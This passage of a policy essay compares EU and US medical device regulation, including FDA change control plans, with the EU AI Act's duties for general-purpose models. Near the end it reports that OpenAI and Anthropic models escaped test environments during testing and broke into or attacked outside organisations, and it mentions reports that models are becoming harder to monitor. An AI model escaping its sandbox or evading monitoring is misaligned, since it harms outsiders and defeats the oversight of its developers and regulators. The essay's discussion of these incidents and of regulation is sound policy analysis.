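The regulation was to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Certificates issued under the old directive were due to expire by May 2024. As that date approached, thousands of devices had no new certificate, and governments feared that hospitals would run out of some of them. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, as the Council of the European Union's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage* explains.

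To benefit from the extension, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024. Applications rose by almost 5,600 between February and June of that year, the largest jump in the Austrian series. Many companies therefore seem to have waited until the last moment. If so, an extension gives the assessors more time but also encourages manufacturers to apply later.

The extension also reduces safety. Implants that notified bodies approved on the old, weaker evidence can stay on sale until ten years after the stricter law was passed. A manufacturer that significantly changes an implant's design loses the extension and needs a new certificate before selling the new version, so the rule favors existing designs and delays improvements.

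A regulator of frontier AI models could easily end up in the same position, because few people outside the developers have experience examining such models. If it set strict requirements before recruiting examiners, it would have to choose between delaying new models and postponing its deadlines. If it postponed them only for models already in use, people would keep using those models even though they had been tested less thoroughly.

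The number of devices Europe has lost is much less certain than the number of certificates it has issued. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the planned reform, states that shortages and withdrawals of critical devices followed the new law, but does not count them. A full count would need a list of the devices on sale before the law, when use of Eudamed, the EU's device database, was not mandatory.

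Most of the evidence therefore comes from manufacturers. RAPS cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the two regulations. This shows that the problem is widespread, but not how serious it is for patients, because a company counts as having cut its range whether it dropped one slow-selling size of catheter or the only device for a rare heart defect in children. Companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to blame the regulation for products they would have dropped anyway.

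Cost figures have a similar weakness. The trade association Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* estimates that the reform could save €3.3 billion a year, about 2% of a European market that the European Commission estimates at €170 billion. That figure is a forecast of what lighter rules would save and doesn't measure what the 2017 regulation has cost.

### Whether patients are safer

The regulation may bring some improvement, since Grennan and Town's results supported more testing before sale and the new factory checks could catch a fraud like PIP's. But doctors learn nothing about a device while it waits in a queue, so a regulation that adds to both testing and waiting could still leave patients worse off.

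Few studies have examined how Europe approves medical devices. Damkjær and colleagues found 139 studies of how regulators approve and monitor devices and how hospitals choose them, but only nine looked at approval in the EU. They attribute the shortage to restricted access to European data. Their search ended in February 2024, when many devices in use still had certificates issued under the old system.

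National implant registries are the most likely source of an answer. *From Registry to Reality* (Holtzman and Redberg, 2025) discusses a review of 46 European registries for stents, heart valves, hips and knees. The review scored each registry on 33 measures of good practice. The typical heart registry reported only 33% of these measures, and the typical orthopaedic registry reported 60%. Some registries do not record the code that identifies the exact device, so researchers cannot reliably combine their data or separate implants certified under the new rules from older ones.

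A convincing study of whether the regulation made implants safer would compare how often surgeons replace artificial hips or heart valves certified under the old and new rules, over the same number of years and in similar patients. Orthopaedic registries may be able to make this comparison first, but few implants certified under the new rules have been in patients for long. Comparing recall counts from before and after 2017 would be misleading, because the regulation also tightened reporting.

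### The plan to simplify the regulation

The European Commission published its reform, the *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, on 16 December 2025. Notified bodies would remain, but they would have a smaller role for lower-risk devices and more freedom over how often they audit. Devices based on well-established technology would face lighter requirements, and breakthrough devices and those for rare conditions would get their own routes. The proposal would also set time limits for conformity assessments and give the European Medicines Agency a larger coordinating role, according to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*.

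Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that certificates would no longer expire after a fixed five years. This could shorten the queue considerably. Renewing the 9,700 first-time certificates every five years would require about 1,900 reviews a year, equal to a third of the certificates that notified bodies issued in the latest year. A renewal probably takes less work than a first review, so the saving in staff time would be smaller. Ending the five-year term would also remove a fixed date on which someone has to look again at how a device has performed.

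In 2024 the European Parliament asked that the rules be revised only after a thorough impact assessment, according to the S&D Group's *Medical device safety is non-negotiable*, a statement from its centre-left members. The Commission evaluated the existing rules and estimated the savings from changing them, but it did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the law's key features would stay the same. That is a weak reason, because the number of audits and how long a certificate lasts can matter to patients as much as the law's basic design.

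The reform had not become law by December 2026. Parliament's health committee adopted its position early that month, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. According to the Council's June progress report, the full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027. The member states, which must also agree, broadly supported the proposal, but several worried about the combined effect of the simplifications and about whether notified bodies could afford the lower fees planned for small manufacturers.

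Industry groups favour the proposal, which Irish Medtech (2025) called a "critical first step". Clinicians' views are more mixed, at least in nuclear medicine. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) credits the 2017 rules with improving patient safety and trust but calls certification too complex, slow and expensive, especially for software and for devices that hospitals make themselves. It asks for lighter rules and more capacity at the notified bodies.

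The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, gave the opinion closest to a patient's view among the formal opinions listed in the Council's report. The EESC's *Proposal for a Regulation* welcomes simplification as long as it protects patient safety, and asks for consistent practice among notified bodies.

The sharpest criticism has come from the testing companies. In its open letter *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband objected that the Commission would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members sell these audits, and one of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified PIP. Even so, the PIP case supports the association's argument.

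Cutting routine visits would be less risky if notified bodies could see early signs of problems and visit where needed. To do this, they would need access to Eudamed that they do not yet have. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked the authorities to grant it.

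## AI medical devices: approving software that changes

Device law in both regions largely assumes that a product doesn't change after review. That holds for a hip implant, but a company can retrain AI software on new data long after the software goes on sale. Regulators have dealt with this problem for years in narrow programs, such as those that look for one disease in one kind of scan. The FDA's main answer is to approve some changes in advance. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are harder to fit into either region's system because they can answer almost any question in many different ways.

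### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, which it says is incomplete. IntuitionLabs, a software company, counted 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) had 510(k) clearance, which relies on comparison with an older product. Another 40 came through De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and 21 had premarket approval (PMA). The 510(k) share was the same at the end of 2025 (1,376 of 1,430 devices), according to a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

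This share is normal for medical devices. On the AI list, 510(k) devices outnumber PMA devices by 74 to one, and among all the devices Dubin and colleagues followed, the ratio was 91 to one. But resemblance to an older product is even less informative for AI than it was for the ASR hip. Two programs that detect the same disease may have been trained on data from different patients and so fail on different ones. Comparing their designs would not reveal this, so the case for a new program depends mostly on how well it has been tested.

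Tests of AI medical devices are often limited. *Navigating FDA's AI Revolution*, a vendor's blog post, cites a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study of 903 AI devices, in which only 2.4% of those with clinical studies had a randomised one. Many companies instead run their software on stored scans with known diagnoses. That is enough for a program that only measures the size of a heart chamber. For a program that recommends which patients to treat first, this kind of test shows how often the software is right but not whether patients do better.

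Recalls are a poor guide to how AI devices perform after sale, because a program that gradually gets worse may never cause an event that anyone would report. If it used to miss 8% of brain bleeds and now misses 12%, each missed bleed looks much like the earlier ones, and only someone counting them will notice the change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening."

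### Approving changes before the company makes them

Normally, a company that makes a significant change to a cleared device has to file a new submission. This can discourage improvements to AI software, because a company may leave an outdated version in use to avoid another review. In Europe, changes wait in the same review queue as new products.

The FDA's alternative is the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA clears both, the company can make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as an FDA clearance letter explains. A major change to the intended use still requires a new submission. The agency accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized it to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

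A plan has three main parts. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version, and which results would count as failure. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

As an invented example, suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and alerts a radiologist. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals. The inputs, the alert and the intended use must stay the same. Before each release, the company has to test the new version on scans from hospitals that contributed no training data, including 500 scans with a bleed. The new version fails if:

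- it finds fewer than 90% of the bleeds
- it raises a false alarm on more than 10% of the scans without a bleed
- its detection rate for any type of scanner falls more than five percentage points below that of the cleared version.

The company retrains the software and gets these results, with false alarms within the limit:

| Scans with a bleed | Cleared version finds | Retrained version finds |
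|---|---|---|
| 420 from fixed scanners | 386 (91.9%) | 399 (95.0%) |
| 80 from portable scanners | 74 (92.5%) | 66 (82.5%) |
| All 500 | 460 (92.0%) | 465 (93.0%) |

The new version is better overall, but it fails because it has become much worse on portable scanners, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to move. The company has to keep the old version on sale. It can add more portable scans to the training data and try again. If the next version passes, the company can release it, tell hospitals what has changed and record the results, all without asking the FDA. To make the software look for tumours as well, the company needs a new submission.

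Without the third condition, the plan in this example would have been too weak, because the company could have released a version that missed more bleeds in the sickest patients. The plan should also require enough scans from each group. With only 80 portable scans, a fall of five percentage points is four more missed bleeds, which could easily be chance. It should also limit repeated attempts. If a version that is too poor to release has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tests ten such versions on fresh scans has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. If the company reuses the same scans, it can gradually tune its software to them.

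A change plan combines risk-benefit and conformity-based approval. The FDA first judges the device and the plan, and the company then checks each new version against requirements set in advance. The second step is a form of conformity assessment that the manufacturer does itself. After the PIP scandal, a regulator would want to check that the company had run the tests and that hospitals were using the version that passed.

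Britain's draft rules for devices before sale also cover such plans, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how a team at NHS England, which runs the English health service, tried designing updates in advance for a tool that uses a language model.

### Has any language model been authorised?

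A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Yet in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software in which patients talk to a large language model.

The clearance that UpDoc appears to mean dates from December 2025. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software for managing medication in adults with type 2 diabetes. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, explains how the software probably works. A patient reports blood sugar readings and symptoms by voice or text. The software turns the conversation into structured data,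 then works out the next insulin dose using a fixed calculation that the doctor has set up for that patient. The conversational part then tells the patient the dose.

The FDA cleared UpDoc as equivalent to an older insulin dose calculator, and the company submitted no clinical testing. UpDoc's change plan forbids changes to the dosing logic. The company said in 2024 that it used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but the FDA's public record names none. Innolitics cautions that the June announcement might refer to a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published.

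If both statements are about the same product, the FDA may regard UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational front end, which would reconcile them. Keeping the language model out of the calculation prevents it from inventing a dose. But the model could still record a blood sugar reading of 115 as 150, and the calculation would then give the wrong dose even though it ran correctly.

It is hard to say how many devices use language models in this way. In its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, FDA asks companies to disclose such functions in their public summaries so that it can identify them in a future version of the list. The EU has no comparable public list of AI devices.

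European law has no separate test for medical language models. The 2017 regulation places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of its four classes, so a notified body must examine it. But as in the United States, software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Britain left the EU before the regulation applied and still uses rules based on the 1993 directive. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the makers of many AI products in Britain place them in Class I themselves, without an outside examination. The British regulator, the MHRA, has confirmed that some tools that only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

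Relying on intended use leaves a large gap. Commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's device rules, although MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. A small company must submit its diabetes tool for review, but a much larger company can offer a chatbot that answers the same patients' questions about insulin without review, as long as it doesn't market the chatbot for that purpose.

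### Examining software like a doctor

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the discussion paper would rate the risk of each function by how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that drafts a leaflet on healthy eating would score low on both, and one that changes insulin doses on its own would score high on both.

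Because nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The software would first take standard tests of its medical knowledge, analysis and safety. The company would then check it under more realistic conditions, which might mean running it on past patients' records, having it talk to actors playing patients, or using it in "shadow" mode, where it makes recommendations on real cases but nobody acts on them.

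This would be better than asking whether the software resembles an older product, but the comparison with doctors has limits. A doctor who passes an exam on heart failure can usually handle a differently worded case, but a language model may not. A doctor's mistakes also affect only that doctor's patients, while a faulty update can reach every hospital that uses the software on the same day.

The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Grennan and Town's results for stents support this trade if monitoring is fast and reliable. Essure shows the danger of unreliable monitoring, since the study the FDA ordered lost contact with too many women. Lenz notes that the FDA's guidance already allows such trades but that the agency has been reluctant to make them. A pilot programme called TEMPO goes further and lets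 some companies collect data from real patients without premarket authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it proposes no policy and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt the ideas it discusses. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds of comments had arrived by the October deadline. Healthcare provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, in the groups' view, developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Developers know their models best, but hospitals are often the first to see how a tool behaves with their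 own patients, so both need to take part in monitoring.

### Learner plates for new models

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares its main proposal to L-plates, the signs that British learner drivers must display. A new AI model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation only after proving safe and effective in real use. HTN reports that hospitals taking part would have to show they were ready to supervise it.

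The Commission also recommends monitoring AI devices throughout their working life, letting the public search for safety problems with particular devices, and giving the MHRA stronger powers, including the power to issue fines. These are only recommendations, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says a government response will follow.

Staged authorisation limits how many patients a bad model can harm before anyone notices, but it is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous advice once in every 20,000 consultations. A first stage of 10,000 consultations would have about a 60% chance of producing no dangerous advice. If the health service then used the model in ten million consultations a year, it would give dangerous advice about 500 times a year. Monitoring therefore has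 to continue after a model gets its full licence.

The supervisors also need time to do their job. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the "real test" would be whether the health service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale. A doctor who has to check hundreds of AI outputs a day may start approving them without reading them properly.

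### Models that hospitals build themselves

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in a 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* article that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, as RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan. In a 2025 essay for AEI, the think tank where he works, Gottlieb had warned that treating advanced AI tools as medical devices could keep them out of electronic patient records, where they might be most useful.

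There is a good case for treating teaching hospitals differently when they build models for their own patients. They can test a model on those patients' records, see the outcomes and switch it off the same day, and they have no sales to protect. Owens told MedTech Dive that such centres already examine AI tools closely. A comparable EU exception lets hospitals make and use their own devices without a CE mark under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs.

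But a hospital that builds, approves and uses a model has nobody independent to question its judgement, and its staff may be reluctant to abandon a project they have spent years on. A model that works at one hospital may also fail at another with different patients or equipment. The case for lighter rules is therefore much stronger while the model stays where its makers can watch it than after they share it with other hospitals.

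### What depends on a fixed medical use

Most of these methods work because the software has a stated medical purpose. The brain scan program can make two kinds of error, and testers can measure both with a few thousand scans. A general-purpose model can fail in more ways than anyone can list, and a good score in one area is weak evidence of how it will do in others. It also has no defined group of patients for whom a regulator could weigh its benefits against its risks.

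Change plans are also harder to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single task to limit what an update can do. The FDA can let a company retrain a bleed detector without a new review because the new version must still only detect bleeds. An update meant to make a general-purpose model better at programming may also make it better at finding security flaws, and the developer may not know that until after training. The developer could still state in advance which test results would stop a release, but that would cover only the dangers it had thought to test for.

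Supervision is also easier in medicine. UpDoc works within limits that a doctor has set for each patient, and British hospitals would have to prove they could supervise a learner model. Most people who use a general-purpose model have no expert checking its answers, and some use it because they cannot check the answers themselves.

The FDA has so far avoided judging general-purpose models. Under its discussion paper, a company that builds a device on another developer's model would have to show that the finished device is safe and effective. The developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. But submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Hundreds of approved devices could therefore rely on the same model without any regulator having decided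 whether the model itself was safe to release.

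## The EU AI Act: conformity rules for general-purpose models

The FDA regulates a general-purpose model only once someone turns it into a device. The European Union also regulates the model itself. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, builds on the same product law as the CE mark and applies that law with few changes to AI systems for certain sensitive uses. Developers can release general-purpose models without a certificate or prior permission, but developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can step in if they fail to. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. By early December it had demanded information from more than 30 companies but had not announced any fine or withdrawn a model.

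### High-risk systems and the CE mark

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) distinguishes systems from models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component that gives it most of its abilities. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that other EU laws require an outside body to examine. This second category includes many AI medical devices.

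The provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among others. It then carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. As with medical devices, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply.

Outside examination is less common under the Act than it is for high-risk medical devices. For hiring, credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider checks its own system without a notified body. For face recognition and other biometric systems, the provider can do this only if it has applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission; otherwise it needs a notified body. For a medical device, the notified body that examines the device also examines the AI.

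The Act has its own version of the FDA's change plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes it described in the original one.

Relying on intended use creates the same problem here as in device law. If a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must normally give the firm documents, technical access and information about known weaknesses, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer may therefore be able to avoid this work by adding a sentence to its terms.

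### Missing standards and postponed deadlines

In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft went out for public comment in October 2025. It covered quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, not how well its AI performs.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or digital omnibus on AI, cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that only eight member states had named their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

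| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the list of uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The EU had made the same mistake with its 2017 medical device regulation, and the remedy again gives companies a reason to launch early and leave old versions unchanged. A high-risk AI system already on sale when the new rules start can stay on sale without an assessment until its provider significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

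Notified bodies that already examine devices can assess the AI inside them for now, provided they apply for separate authorisation by 28 January 2028. These bodies already take more than a year to issue device certificates.

### Which models carry extra duties

All providers of general-purpose models must document how they built the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security.

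The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments it was trained on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over it, though the two models might be almost equally capable.

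The threshold sorts models by risk, as risk classes do for devices, but training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Still, developers can estimate compute before training ends, which they can't do with a model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

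The resulting system differs from device law at almost every step:

| | Class III medical device | AI system for hiring | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of detailed requirements | Harmonised standards | Harmonised standards, still incomplete in mid-2026 | Code of practice and the provider's own framework |
| Who checks before sale | Notified body | Provider | Provider, often with outside evaluators |
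| Outcome | Certificate and CE mark | Declaration and CE mark | Report to the Commission |

The Act doesn't require evidence of benefit for the AI cases in any of the three columns. The FDA could accept the SAPIEN valve's higher stroke risk because more patients survived with it, but a model's provider only has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### From notification to incident reports

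The Act states the duties for these models in a few sentences and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) appeared in July 2025. A provider that follows the Code goes through five steps.

The provider first notifies the Commission, within two weeks after the model passes the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notice can therefore arrive while the model is still in training.

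Next, the provider writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will find, measure and limit serious risks. The Code requires every signatory to examine four of these risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the provider describes levels of risk and the protections it will have in place when a model reaches each level. A framework document from METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, indicates the scope with headings that include estimated timelines to higher risk levels, the resources evaluators need, and reports on the risks of using a model inside the company.

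The provider then evaluates the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

The fourth step is a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, the report describes the model and how the provider assessed and reduced its risks. The provider must submit it before putting the model on the market but doesn't have to wait for a reply, so the AI Office could find a serious weakness in the report after millions of people have started using the model.

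In the last step, the provider has to watch for serious incidents and report them for as long as the model is in use. The law firm BCLP gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. For other incidents, the provider has up to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The provider then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Signatories also have to monitor outside sources such as news reports and research papers, and give users a way to report incidents.

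This last duty addresses a weakness of device reporting, in which regulators depended heavily on what manufacturers chose to pass on. But while patients with a broken implant usually know they have one, the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model, if any, the attacker used.

### Who signed the Code, and what following it proves

The first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developers were on the list.

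Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove a company's legal duties. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs describe the Code as one voluntary way of complying. A company that rejects the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other means.

Sources disagree on whether regulators will presume that the Code's signatories comply with the Act. According to the 2026 omnibus, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that regulators will presume compliance. The omnibus is the better authority because it is the EU's own later account of its law.

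Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and the 2023 request for standards did not cover general-purpose models. A company that signs the Code of Practice can use it as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still conclude that the company's evaluations were too weak. This arrangement is less predictable for companies than medical device law, but it is safer for the public while nobody can write a standard good enough to justify the presumption.

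### Certifying without a settled test

The Act requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but there is less agreement on how to test for dangerous capabilities than this wording implies. Two teams that test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may get opposite results without either making a mistake, whereas two laboratories that test a heart valve against ISO 5840 should get nearly the same result because the standard fixes what they measure and how.

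Suppose, using invented numbers, that a framework requires stronger protections once a model can break into a simulated company network. The model succeeds in 2% of attempts. One team gives it ten attempts, and another gives it 200.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts | 2% | 18% |
| 200 attempts | 2% | 98% |
| 10 attempts with better tools | 10% | 65% |

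If a model succeeds at a task only occasionally, a team that tests it a few times will probably report that it can't do the task, and a team that tests it many times will almost certainly report that it can. Better software tools can also change the result. A real attacker might make thousands of attempts with tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests.

A standard could fix the number of attempts and the tools, which would make results comparable, but it would not settle what success rate is too dangerous. Valve engineers could draw on long experience, but nobody has similar evidence connecting test scores to cyberattacks, let alone to biological weapons. A fixed test would also become outdated quickly, and developers could train their models to pass it.

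The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods instead of prescribing particular tests, and it lets each provider define its own risk levels. This is sensible while methods are changing, but it means the provider writes much of the specification it then checks itself against. An examiner could confirm that the provider had followed its framework, but would have no agreed standard for judging whether the framework was strict enough. Under medical device law, a manufacturer chooses its examiner but does not usually write the standard that the examiner applies.

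The difficulty affects some duties less than others. An examiner can already check whether a developer protects its model from theft, whether test environments are cut off from the internet, whether incident reports arrive on time and whether the released model is the one that evaluators tested. These are ordinary conformity questions, and two competent examiners would usually agree on the answers. Checking that the released model is the one tested would guard against a fraud like PIP's.

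The EU has nonetheless begun preparing for wider certification. The omnibus lists the kinds of AI that a notified body can seek authorisation to examine in high-risk systems, including generative AI and "Agentic AI" (AI that carries out tasks on its own). Authorisation in these categories will have little value until notified bodies have reliable tests.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and order its provider to fix problems. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

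A company that runs its model on its own servers can recall it by switching it off for everyone in Europe within hours, much faster than a manufacturer could recall a hip implant. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may already have a copy, and no order to the company can retrieve those copies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the requests went to over 30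 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. The requests covered copyright as well as safety.

Two incidents made the safety questions urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. A headline in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about timing.

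OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

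### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The incidents happened during testing, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the incidents. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an escape does not qualify.

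The Commission also has good arguments on its side. The duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks from a model's development. Under a passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should report serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". A preamble does not create duties by itself, but courts use it to interpret those in the main text. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

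The Commission probably has a stronger case if the models involved were already on sale in Europe, because their providers would then clearly have had continuing duties. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions were available there. The exemption is a much bigger obstacle for a research model that never goes on sale.

The exemption makes sense for most products. A heart valve on a laboratory bench can't injure a patient, so device law can safely start with clinical trials and sale. An AI model connected to the internet can harm outsiders before it has any customers. If the lawyers are right, the Act's coverage of the most capable models is weakest at the stage when developers know the least about them.

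### Self-certification and the case for a code

The main criticism of these rules is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Several civil society groups make this point in an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell and summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The groups want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for instance on how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in tests. They also want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

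PIP's auditors relied on records that the company had prepared for them, and a framework or model report could mislead in the same way. Even without fraud, a developer under competitive pressure could follow every step of the Code and still choose the easier test or the more generous limit. Inside IT quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as seeing a clear risk that competition will push companies to release products without enough testing.

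The argument for the Code is that it can change faster than law. The drafters finished it in nine months, while CEN and Cenelec were still working on their standards three years after the Commission's request. If the Act had prescribed specific tests in 2024, developers might now be running tests that every frontier model passes or that no longer measure anything important.

The omnibus took under eight months from the Commission's proposal to adoption, slightly less time than the Code took. Legislators can evidently act fast when companies and governments both want rules delayed. A stricter law would probably take much longer, but a stricter code would also meet resistance, because its signatories are free to leave.

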